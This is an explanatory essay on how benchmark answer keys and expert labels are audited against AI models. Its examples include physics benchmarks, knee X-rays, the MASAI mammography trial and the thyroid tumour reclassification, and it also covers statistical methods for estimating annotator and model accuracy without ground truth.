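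People tend to accept whatever option is in front of them (the default effect), which probably raised all the acceptance rates in this experiment. But this applied to the keys' links as much as to the models', so it doesn't easily explain why the models did as well or better. A separate weakness is that the checkers couldn't add missing links, so a cautious model that marked only famous names would get a high acceptance rate and still miss half the text.

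Writing a label is also a different task from checking one. An annotator who labels from scratch gives one answer and doesn't say whether others would be acceptable, while a checker decides whether a given answer is good enough. Someone asked to name the tone of an email might write "impatient" but readily accept "rude". Scoring against a key that was labeled from scratch will therefore count many answers as wrong that a checker would accept, even if nobody has made a mistake.

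The risk of deference is greater when reviewers see the model's answer and know where it came from. The physics students saw the reference answer, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. If that review was persuasive but wrong, two students could have made the same mistake, and comparing their judgments would not have revealed it. The physics audit did not test how often reviewers were misled. Huang and colleagues' experts also saw the agents' arguments, but the correct answers were known, so the researchers could measure how often a bad argument succeeded.

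*PaperAnchor* (2026) shows how much a reviewer's information can matter, although its reviewers were AI models checking numbers that other AI systems had written into papers. Reviewers who could read the writing systems' notes recorded 40 errors. A new review of the contested items, done without those notes, disagreed with 17 of the 40. It is usually possible to hide the existing answer from reviewers. In an audit for *HEART-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about how fictional characters would behave, three experts who could not see the key all chose its answer on 157 of 176 questions. A fourth expert, who could see the key, upheld it on the other 19. Two of the three had also chosen its answer on those, so the key was probably reasonable, but their independent choices are much better evidence of that than the fourth expert's approval.

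Benchmark writers can also defer to models before any audit begins. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that contributors to a mathematics benchmark sometimes changed their own answers after reading the models' replies. These changes probably removed mistakes, but they also make later agreement between those models and the key weaker evidence that both are right.

### Errors that nobody disputes

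Most audits examine only the cases where models and labels conflict, because checking everything takes a lot of work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, checked the multiple-choice keys of three statistics exams, but only for questions where at most one model matched the key. It found two wrong answers in one exam's key and none in the others. This method would have missed any wrong answer that two or more models shared with the key.

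An audit by Ansari and colleagues shows how much a review of only a model's consistent failures can miss. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions in their fifth benchmark, which covered condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. The instructions asked them to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found flaws in 30 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol had matched the original key at least once in four attempts on 36 of the 50 questions, and never on the other 14. Even if all 14 were flawed, reviewing only those would have missed the other 16 flawed questions, more than half of the total.

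Some of these questions merely lacked an assumption, and the model may have supplied the one the author intended. Even if that assumption was sensible, matching the answer key on such a question doesn't show that the answer follows from the question as written.

An easy remedy is to check a random sample of the cases where the model and the answer key agree. For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long conversations, a separate AI model reviewed all 1,533 items. The researchers then read 119 of the items it had not flagged and found no faulty answers. If 2.5% of the unflagged items had been faulty, a random sample of that size would have contained none only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably lower. However, readers can't catch errors that they would make themselves. Finding those requires an outside check, such as a biopsy for a medical diagnosis.

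### Mistakes and moved boundaries

Audits often report one total for "errors", although they make different kinds of corrections. Some corrections supply the answer that the existing rules required. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a set of tax calculations whose reference answers came from a program. The instructions set a minimum of zero for one line of the form, but the program did not apply it. Applying the minimum changed 27 of 300 answers. Like the arithmetic slip about the stars, this was a mistake by the benchmark's own standard, so correcting it did not require anyone to reconsider what the question meant.

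Other corrections add information missing from the question. One problem in the physics audit required the energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two common conventions it used, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The repaired problem specifies the convention. Before the repair, neither the key nor a model that used the other convention was necessarily wrong.

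The way a question is corrected can also decide whether the model or the key was right. Another physics question asked whether a weight on a spring with some friction could return to its resting position more quickly if the friction were reduced below a certain level. The key had "no" and the model answered "yes". With less friction the weight can reach the resting position sooner but then swings past it, so the model was right about the question as written. A reviewer thought the author might have meant returning without overshooting, in which case the key would be right. An editor could change the answer to "yes", which would make the model right, or add "without overshooting" to the question, which would make the key right. The choice depends on what the author wanted to test, which can't be determined from the physics alone. Ansari and colleagues excluded the question.

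Some labels were defensible when annotators made them. Huang and colleagues also checked disagreements between their agent and SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with labels and supporting evidence. One claim was that medicines for attention deficit disorder don't raise the risk of serious heart problems in young and middle-aged adults. Annotators had labeled it true based on research that found no increase. A reviewer later marked it false because newer studies with longer follow-up had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The label was accurate for the older evidence, so it was a mistake only if it was meant to record what is true rather than what that evidence showed.

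In the same collection, the agent disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the evidence supplied with the label did not support the label. For the other 17, reviewers compared the reasons for the label with the agent's reasons, without knowing which were which. They sided with the label on 6 and the agent on 4, and couldn't decide on 7. Huang and colleagues estimate the agent's accuracy at 94.7%, up from 84.6% against the original labels, by assuming that the undecided cases would split in the same proportion as the decided ones. But some of the undecided claims may have no clear answer, in which case neither side should be counted as correct.

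The audits of difficult exams rarely give separate totals for wrong answers and unclear questions. The 143 faulty items in the physics audit include both, as do the 42% in FrontierMath, where some problems may only have needed clearer wording. Zhai and colleagues did classify faults separately for the question, the answer and the worked solution, so readers can tell a wrong answer from an ambiguous question. Without this distinction, a high error rate shows that the benchmark was unreliable but not how often its authors were mistaken.

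When people disagree about a subjective label, they usually disagree about where the boundary lies. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied labels for emotions and moral judgments, and asked whether each label was reasonable instead of whether it was correct. They call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept some line of reasoning that leads to it. By that standard, a model and an annotator who disagree about whether a blunt email is rude may both have given reasonable answers. If so, an auditor who changes the label to match the model is choosing one reading of "rude" for everyone who later uses the key, rather than correcting a mistake.

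## What happens when an outside check can settle the case?

In medicine, an outside check can show that a model was right when every doctor who looked at the image was wrong. Doctors can often examine tissue from a lump that looked suspicious on a scan, wait to see whether a patient falls ill, or ask the patient what hurts. An auditor who re-reads a disputed email or exam question has little more information than the annotator had.

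### Knee X-rays and pain

Knee osteoarthritis wears away the joint and often hurts. Radiologists usually rate it from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). The grades match patients' pain poorly. Some people with badly damaged joints feel little pain, while others with nearly normal X-rays feel a lot. In the United States, Black patients also report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, makes the same damage hurt more. Another is that the scale, developed decades ago in white British populations, misses some of the damage.

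In 2021, researchers in the United States published a test of these explanations. They trained a neural network on X-rays labelled with the patients' own pain scores instead of radiologists' grades. According to slides on the study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find. The network learned from about 25,000 examples from 2,877 patients, then predicted the pain of 1,295 other patients from their X-rays alone.

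On a pain scale of 0 to 100, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers calculated how much of this gap remained among patients with equally damaged knees, measuring damage first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

| Measure of damage | Remaining gap | Share of gap explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.6 points | – |
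| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network explained nearly five times as much of the gap as the grade did. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, so causes outside the knee may matter too. The network also predicted individual patients' pain poorly, accounting for 16% of the variation between patients, compared with 10% for the grades.

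When the researchers left all Black patients out of the training data, the network explained only 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large groups that included Black patients averaged 4.9 times as much. This fits the suspicion that the original scale missed something because its developers studied too narrow a population.

### Did the network measure the same thing?

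The researchers also sorted the network's predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the radiologists' five grades. The groups matched the grades for only 49% of knees. If the radiologists' grades had been treated as correct, about half of the network's predictions would have counted as errors.

A radiologist who gives a low grade to a very painful knee has made no mistake if they followed the scale correctly. The scale rates visible features, such as bony growths and a narrowed joint space, not pain. If "severity" means what the scale rates, the network was measuring something other than severity.

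But doctors grade knees to learn how badly the joint is damaged, partly to decide who might benefit from a knee replacement. If "severe" means having the kind of damage that makes a knee hurt, pain is evidence of severity, and the network found signs of severity that the scale leaves out. The National Academies slides argue that if pain is predictable from an image of the knee, then the pain is in the knee and not in the patient's head or way of coping.

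That inference is a little too quick, because an X-ray may also contain traces of a patient's age, weight or working life, which could be linked to pain in other ways. When the researchers allowed for age, weight, past injuries and several other factors, the network's predictions still tracked pain. But the researchers could not say which features of the image the network was using, so they could not show that those features caused the pain.

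The results of surgery would provide a stricter test. In a simulation, the researchers used the network's prediction instead of the grade to decide which knees might qualify for replacement, and the share of Black patients' knees that qualified doubled from 11% to 22%. If replacing those additional knees relieved pain as well as other knee replacements do, that would be good evidence that the network had detected the damage surgeons care about. The study included no such operations, so it is plausible but unproven that the network's prediction was a better measure of the concept doctors already had.

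The network's prediction doesn't override a patient's report, because someone who reports severe pain is in pain even if the prediction was low. Patients' reports can show that a radiologist's grade is a poor guide to pain, but they show that the grade is wrong about severity only if severity was meant to include whatever makes the knee hurt.

### Recognising race from a scan

Black patients reported more pain, so the network could have explained part of the racial gap in pain by learning to recognise which X-rays were theirs, without detecting any damage.

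This is a realistic worry. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that ordinary image models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists cannot do this. The researchers tested several possible explanations, including differences in body mass, breast density and disease, but none accounted for the models' accuracy. The models even did well on images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer tell they were X-rays.

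The patients' own statements about their race are an outside check, and they confirm that the models could recognise it. But a model trained to recognise pneumonia might also use race if that helped it predict the labels, which nobody training it would want. Suppose doctors had missed pneumonia more often in Black patients. A model that could recognise race would match the doctors' labels better by missing those cases too. Laboratory tests on all the patients would expose the mistake, but checking only whether patients were later diagnosed with pneumonia might not, because the same doctors could miss the disease again.

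The knee researchers therefore checked whether their network still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income and education. It did, and it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades in every group they examined. Recognising race may have contributed to the result, but it can't explain all of it. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, which uses the knee research as a case study, points out that the work was new because the researchers built an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity, while much of the debate concerns algorithms that make inequality worse.

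### Two checks in one mammography trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a much larger test. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or to screening with an AI system. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the AI group, software gave nearly every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10 and one read the rest, which reduced the number of readings by 44%. The software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists were supposed to reveal only after reading the image themselves. The trial compared radiologists with and without a model's help, and did not test the model alone.

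The researchers used two outside checks. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, counted cancers found at screening and confirmed them from pathologists' reports on tissue. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. Radiologists may have overlooked an interval cancer at screening, or it may have grown since.

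| | With AI | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. An increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but the figures are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse by this measure, and it did. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against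 59). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers present them only as descriptive results.

Some disagreements between the software and the radiologists also never led to a biopsy. The software placed 655 mammograms in its highest-risk category, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of them. In the other 400 or so cases, the radiologists overruled the software, so no biopsy followed from the screening. If one of these women had a cancer that caused no symptoms for two years, the radiologist's decision would count as correct in the trial.

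### Would all the extra cancers have caused harm?

The researchers assigned women at random, so the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet by the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening would have caused symptoms within two years, that group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer.

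Interval cancers were never likely to fall by 76. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers at the previous screening, which would be 19 to 28 of the 93 in the standard group. The rest were probably invisible at the time or had not yet developed.

Random differences between the groups may account for some of the 65 additional diagnoses. Many others were probably dangerous cancers that the AI group's radiologists caught early, and similar cancers in the standard group will appear at a later screening. But some might never have caused symptoms, and finding a cancer like that is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm because the pathologist is right that the tissue meets the definition of cancer. The woman would have lived just as long without knowing about it, and may now have surgery and radiotherapy she doesn't need.

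Doctors usually can't tell which women were overdiagnosed. They treat nearly everyone with a diagnosis, and once a tumour is removed, they can't see what it would have done. Researchers therefore have to compare groups over many years. If both MASAI groups had the same kind of screening from now on and the AI group then had about 65 fewer cancers than the standard group, the extra cancers would have been ones that screening found early. If the AI group's surplus remained, some of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

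*Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, by Allegretto, reports a British study which estimated that about 3.7% of the cancers found by the national screening programme were overdiagnosed. That estimate may not apply to the additional cancers in MASAI, since two radiologists without AI would presumably often have missed them.

When the first MASAI results appeared, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that fears of overdiagnosis would lessen if cancers in the two groups had similar grades and biological types. Hernström and colleagues later published these details. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ (not yet invasive), and 12 of those were high-grade. Low-grade in situ cancers are among the most likely to be harmless, and the AI group had no more of the most common low-grade kind than the standard group.

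The other 53 extra cancers were invasive, and 33 of those were grade I cancers, which tend to grow slowly. But the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the standard group. So AI support seems to have helped radiologists find both dangerous cancers and some that might have stayed harmless for a long time. Even an identical mix of cancers in the two groups would not rule out overdiagnosis, because standard screening also causes some.

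### A score that rises when nobody benefits

Gommers and colleagues report that AI support raised the sensitivity of screening, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening caught. Screening caught 262 of 355 cancers (73.8%) in the standard group and 338 of 420 (80.5%) in the AI group.

An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success in this calculation. Suppose all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Sensitivity would still have risen to 338/(338 + 93) = 78.4%, although no woman would have benefited. Interval cancers did fall, so the real results are better than this, but most of the increase in sensitivity could have happened without that fall.

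Measured sensitivity can also stay high when radiologists miss cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, sensitivity for in situ cancers was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, even though radiologists found 68 in the AI group and only 45 in the standard group. In situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so one that radiologists miss is unlikely to come to light before the next screening. If it stays undetected until then, it isn't counted as a miss and doesn't lower sensitivity.

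The MASAI researchers describe many of the extra cancers as "clinically relevant", which Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains as having the potential to progress. This category is narrower than cancer and probably closer to what women hope screening will find. But neither a biopsy nor two years of follow-up measures that potential directly. A biopsy shows what the cells look like now, and doctors use that to estimate what the cells might do later.

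The National Health Service has begun recruiting for a still larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives its length as three years. A trial this large should let researchers measure any change in interval cancers more precisely, but three years may be too short to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

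### A thyroid tumour that stopped being cancer

Pathologists had to consider whether a possibly harmless thyroid tumour, the encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma, should count as a cancer. Its cell nuclei resembled those of other thyroid cancers, but a capsule often surrounded the tumour and the cells had not broken through it. Doctors commonly removed the patient's whole thyroid and then gave radioactive iodine.

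An international panel of pathologists gathered cases with long follow-up. All 109 patients whose tumours had not invaded the capsule or nearby blood vessels were alive with no sign of the disease after at least ten years. Among 101 patients with invasive tumours, 12 had a recurrence or another bad outcome. In 2016 the panel renamed the non-invasive kind "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features". A neoplasm is any abnormal growth, so the new name no longer described the tumour as a cancer.

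A model that classified one of these tumours as cancer would have been correct under an answer key from 2015 and incorrect under one from 2017, even though the tumours looked the same under the microscope.

The follow-up showed that these tumours very rarely cause harm after surgery, but it left open whether a harmless tumour could still be a cancer. The finding was a good reason to change the boundary, though the panel could have kept the old name and advised surgeons to do less. It chose the change because it wanted to spare patients the fear and excessive treatment that came with the word "carcinoma".

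Experts had to decide what "cancer" covered as well as find out how these tumours behaved. If the word had always meant a tumour that can spread, pathologists would simply have discovered that their earlier diagnoses were wrong. But they also diagnosed this cancer by its nuclei, and as long as they expected tumours with such nuclei to be dangerous, they didn't need to choose between the two criteria.

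The new category can still be wrong in places. Some later studies found tumours that met the criteria but had spread to lymph nodes, and pathologists tightened the criteria in response. They had already decided that the name should apply only to tumours with very little risk, so evidence about the risk could show that the criteria were flawed.

Some doctors have proposed a similar change for low-grade in situ tumours of the breast. If they went further and stopped calling any in situ tumour a cancer, the increase in cancers found in MASAI would be 24% instead of 29%, with no new evidence about any of the women.

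### Five AI tools in an American hospital

The labels for many medical AI tools come only from an expert's reading of the image, with no biopsy or follow-up to check it. In a field study published in 2021, Lebovitz and colleagues observed managers at a major US hospital evaluating five such tools. All five had high accuracy figures, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

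The managers looked for reasons and began to question the labels. Doctors are often uncertain what an image shows, so they draw on other information and on skills that a label doesn't record. For example, a radiologist may compare a scan with one from last year, read the patient's history or ask a colleague. In Högberg and colleagues' summary, the tools' ground truth contained the "know-what" of clinical practice but not the "know-how".

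A tool could therefore closely match the labels it was tested against and still disappoint the doctors who used it. One hospital's experience doesn't show how common this is, and a tool can also fail because its new patients or scanners differ from those in its training data. But that experience is a good reason for a hospital to ask how a developer obtained the labels. An accuracy of 94% on lung cancer is stronger evidence that a tool can identify the disease if the labels came from biopsies than if they came from a radiologist who spent a minute on each scan.

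Some readings have no outside check. Radiologists estimate a child's "bone age" by comparing an X-ray of the hand with reference images of children of known ages. The child's actual age can't correct the estimate, because doctors use bone age to find children whose bones are more or less mature than expected for their age. Whether a reading is correct depends largely on the reference images and the method, so there would be little reason to think a model was right if it contradicted every competent radiologist using them.

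### Which ground truth should count?

Högberg and colleagues regard a project's ground truth as one of several that were possible, since different choices would have produced different labels. In their example, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and was right 74% of the time. Its developers then merged the types into 5 broader ones, and a newly trained model scored 92%. People choosing a landing site for a rover have to decide which differences in terrain matter and how much accuracy they need, because neither set of labels is right in itself.

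They also criticise two common views of the expert, as an oracle who always knows the answer and as a sensor that records what is there without interpreting it. Neither fits the evidence that radiologists disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings.

Some ground truths are better than others. Once mission planners have chosen their five types of terrain, they can't make a field of boulders smooth by agreeing that it is. Högberg and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They want developers to state the choices behind their labels and, where possible, to build several ground truths for the same problem and test the model on each. The MASAI results show why this is useful.

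| What "cancer" might mean | Outside check | With AI | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue that a pathologist classifies as cancer | Biopsy or surgery after screening | 338 found | 262 found |
| Cancer that has invaded nearby tissue | Biopsy or surgery after screening | 270 found | 217 found |
| Cancer that comes to light between screenings | Two years of follow-up | 82 missed or new | 93 missed or new |
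| Cancer that would kill the woman if untreated | None for an individual woman | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two rows clearly favour AI support, while the third favours it only tentatively. The last row is probably closest to the reason for having a screening programme, but doctors can't leave cancers untreated to find out. The best available substitute is to compare deaths in large groups over many years.

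Even a check that involves almost no interpretation can fit one concept and not another. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars. To count as fresh, a crater had to be missing from an earlier picture of the same place and present in a later one. That is excellent evidence that the crater formed between the two dates. But a crater that formed last year in a place with no earlier picture would be catalogued as "not fresh". Suppose a model recognised that crater as new from the dust around it. The model would be right if "fresh" meant "recent", but wrong if it meant "known from two pictures to be recent". The pictures can't show which meaning the researchers intended, so the researchers have to decide that before using the pictures to correct the model.

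## Can annotator error be told apart from a difference in meaning without an answer key?

Developers often have no biopsy, later photograph or patient's report to check a label against. They may have only several people's labels and a model's answers, but these still give some information about who is right. People who are usually right will usually agree with one another, so someone who often disagrees with everyone else is probably less accurate. With a few assumptions, a developer can use these patterns of agreement to estimate each person's accuracy.

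### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose annotators A and B and a model sort the same photographs of moles, half of which show malignant moles. Each of the three errs equally often on malignant and benign moles, and their errors are independent. If A is right with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

p = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

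Equivalently, 2p − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). This rescaling gives guessing a score of 0 and perfection a score of 1, and two people's rescaled agreement is the product of their rescaled accuracies.

Say that A and B agree on 68% of the photographs, and that the model agrees with each of them on 74%. The rescaled agreement rates are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.48. Multiplying the two rates that involve A and dividing by the third gives

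(2a − 1)² = 0.36 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.36.

So 2a − 1 is 0.6, and A is 80% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for B. The model's rescaled accuracy is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8, which makes it 90% accurate. The model is therefore more accurate than both annotators by this calculation, although nobody has examined any tissue. Accuracies of 20%, 20% and 10% also satisfy the equations, so we have to assume that all three are right more often than wrong.

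*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a general version of this method for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. It allows for more than two categories and for personal habits, such as a tendency to overlook mild disease. The calculation starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable people, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

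Researchers now apply the method to AI systems too. *BayesPath* (2026) used it on a model that labels several views of each tissue slide. Without using any correct labels, the method identified the model's main confusions, such as labeling heart tissue as muscle, and a comparison with the true tissue types confirmed them. The calculation used a separate initial assessment of each slide in addition to the model's votes.

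In an example from Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988), three experienced readers independently looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs in chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills.

| Reader | Cases missed, if the majority is always right | Cases missed, estimated from agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.5% | 23.5% |
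| 2 | 25.0% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 25.1% |

Treating the majority as correct made all three readers look better, because a case that two of them missed no longer counted as a case. The estimates in the last column are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men seem to have had the condition.

Reader 2 looks the least accurate and also raised more false alarms. But Walter and Irwig point out that this reader may have used different criteria for "thickening", despite efforts to standardise them. They add that the figures would also fit if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes. In that case, reader 2 may be right when the other two share an error.

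### A shared blind spot reverses the verdict

The last possibility can reverse the result of the mole example. Suppose again that the annotators are 80% accurate and the model 90%, but now the correct answer depends on a faint texture in about 10% of the photographs, and neither annotator has learned to notice it. Both give the same wrong answer on those photographs, calling malignant moles benign as often as they call benign moles malignant. On the rest, each annotator is wrong about 11% of the time, independently of the other.

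The model still agrees with each annotator on 74% of the photographs, but the annotators now agree with each other on 82%. Their rescaled agreement is 0.64, so the method gives each of them a rescaled accuracy of 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. The model's rescaled accuracy becomes 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, which is an accuracy of 80%, so the method has swapped the model's accuracy with the annotators'.

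Collecting more photographs would not expose the mistake. Two 90% accurate annotators with independent errors and an 80% accurate model would produce exactly the same pattern of answers. For every 1,000 photographs, the two situations compare as follows:

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of each annotator | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the model | 80% | 90% |
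| All three agree | 650 | 650 |
| One annotator disagrees with the other two | 180 | 180 |
| Model disagrees with both annotators | 170 | 170 |
| Model is right when it disagrees with both | 8 | 99 |

A developer can observe only the three rows about agreement, which are the same whether the annotators make independent errors or share a blind spot. The developer wants to know how often the model is right when it contradicts both annotators, which the last row gives as about 5% with independent errors and 58% with a shared blind spot.

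Walter and Irwig warn of this reversal in general terms. They expect correlated errors in practice because clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. The method's main assumption is therefore least likely to hold in the cases that matter most for a disputed label, where a model has picked up a feature that the annotators overlook.

A difference in meaning can produce the same numbers. Suppose A and B come from a region where a certain blunt greeting counts as rude, and the model has learned the manners of a region where it doesn't. A and B will agree with each other more than either agrees with the model. The method assumes one true answer for each message, so it will count the model's answers on those greetings as errors. If two annotators came from the model's region and one from the other, it would count that one annotator's answers as errors instead.

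### Do more annotators help?

With three observers and two categories, the method must estimate seven quantities: two error rates for each observer and the share of true cases. The data provide seven independent numbers, so none are left for testing the assumptions. With a fourth observer, there are nine unknowns and fifteen independent numbers, which leaves six for testing.

Suppose a third annotator with the same blind spot joins A and B. If the annotators were each 90% accurate and made independent errors, and the model were 80% accurate, the model would side with one annotator against the other two on about 70 photographs in every 1,000. With the shared blind spot, the number is about 51. A few thousand photographs would probably be enough to distinguish a shared blind spot from independent errors.

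But a failed test does not identify the cause. Walter and Irwig note that errors will also be correlated if some patients are easy to diagnose and others are borderline, and that a poor fit may have nothing to do with dependence between observers. They also warn that such tests may have little power to detect a problem. Statisticians have developed models that allow for correlated errors, but an analyst has to know which diagnostic tests depend on one another, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. Ideally the analyst knows this from how the diagnostic tests work, for example that two of them measure the same substance in the blood. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, observe that researchers often can't tell whether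 such dependence exists.

For annotators, the equivalent knowledge would be that two of them trained at the same hospital or saw the same cropped image. A developer already knows of a similar connection for most models, since they learned from annotators' labels. If a model has also learned the annotators' blind spot, the method will overestimate everyone's accuracy. Suppose that two annotators and a model all miss the decisive feature on 10% of photographs, and that on the rest the annotators are each right 90% of the time and the model 95%, independently. Their true accuracies are 81% and 85.5%, but the method would report about 91% and 95.5%. It would rank them correctly but miss their shared errors on a tenth of the photographs, where all three agree on the wrong answer.

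### A ceiling for people and a floor for the model

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* derives an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, without estimating either accuracy exactly. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotator's upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

The maximum follows from the fact that two annotators agree whenever both are right. They may also agree on a wrong answer, so

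P(A and B agree) ≥ P(A and B are both right).

The proof then assumes that one annotator's being right never makes it less likely that another is right. In that case,

P(A and B are both right) ≥ P(A is right) × P(B is right).

Averaging over all pairs shows that the square of the average accuracy is at most the average agreement:

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement).

This average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the ceiling too high when there are few annotators. The researchers therefore also give an approximate ceiling that excludes those pairs. This ceiling can be slightly too low if annotators differ in skill. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of cases and the approximate ceiling is 77.5%, below their true average accuracy of 80%.

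The first of these arguments still holds when annotators share a blind spot. In the mole example, the blind spot raises agreement from 68% to 82% and the approximate ceiling on accuracy from 82.5% to 90.6%. The annotators' true accuracy is 80%, which is below both ceilings, so the higher ceiling is less informative but still correct.

The minimum for the model's accuracy is less secure. It is the model's rate of agreement with the annotators' combined answer, such as their majority vote, and some of that agreement may be shared mistakes. The model's true accuracy is still at least as high as this rate if, when the vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as the same wrong one. The cases where only the model is right then make up for the shared mistakes.

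*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* applies the test to published results for film reviews and sentence pairs. The table gives the highest-scoring model listed for each task.

| Task | Strict ceiling for average annotator | Approximate ceiling | Floor for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| How positive is it, in five grades? | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
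| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

On two of the tasks, the model's minimum was above even the strict ceiling. Allowing for chance, the researchers could be at least 99.99% confident of this result for sentence pairs but only 62% confident for reviews, where the test set was much smaller. The five-grade result doesn't show whether the model or the annotators are better, because the model's minimum was below the annotators' maximum.

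These confidence levels depend on the assumptions. The researchers tested them by asking people to name the most common colour or shape in pictures of coloured shapes, for which a computer supplied the correct answers. When people's combined answer about shapes was wrong, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%, so the assumption about models held. But these models had learned from computer-generated pictures, presumably labelled with the correct answers, so they could not have picked up annotators' habits. Models for reviews and sentence pairs usually learn from human labels collected in the same way as the test labels.

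A model that has learned those habits can pass the test without being better than the average annotator. Suppose three annotators share the blind spot that covers 10% of cases, and each is right on 90% of the rest. Each is 81% accurate, but any two of them agree on 83.8% of cases, so the approximate ceiling is 91.5%. Their majority vote is wrong on 12.5% of cases. A model that matches the vote on 92% of cases, including every case the vote gets wrong, would be credited with at least 92% accuracy and count as better than the average annotator. It is right on only 92 − 12.5 = 79.5% of cases, slightly below the annotators' 81%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* recommends collecting a few known correct answers to check the assumptions, but for a concept like rudeness it is unclear who could supply them.

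### Waiting since September

All these methods assume that each example has one correct label. For *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), 82 people labeled about 58,000 Reddit comments, choosing from 27 emotions, or "neutral", to describe what the writer was expressing. Three people read each comment, and two more read it if the first three had no label in common. The published labels include an emotion only if at least two people chose it.

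Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, looked up the individual answers to one comment, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" The five readers chose:

- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

Only "approval" has two votes, so it became the comment's label, although three of the five readers had not chosen it.

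Someone whose parcel has finally arrived can be excited, relieved and grateful at once. The instructions allowed several labels and asked readers to choose only those they were reasonably confident about, so the five answers may be partial descriptions of the same mixed feeling, with no disagreement between them. A method that assumes one true emotion would probably still count three of the readers as wrong.

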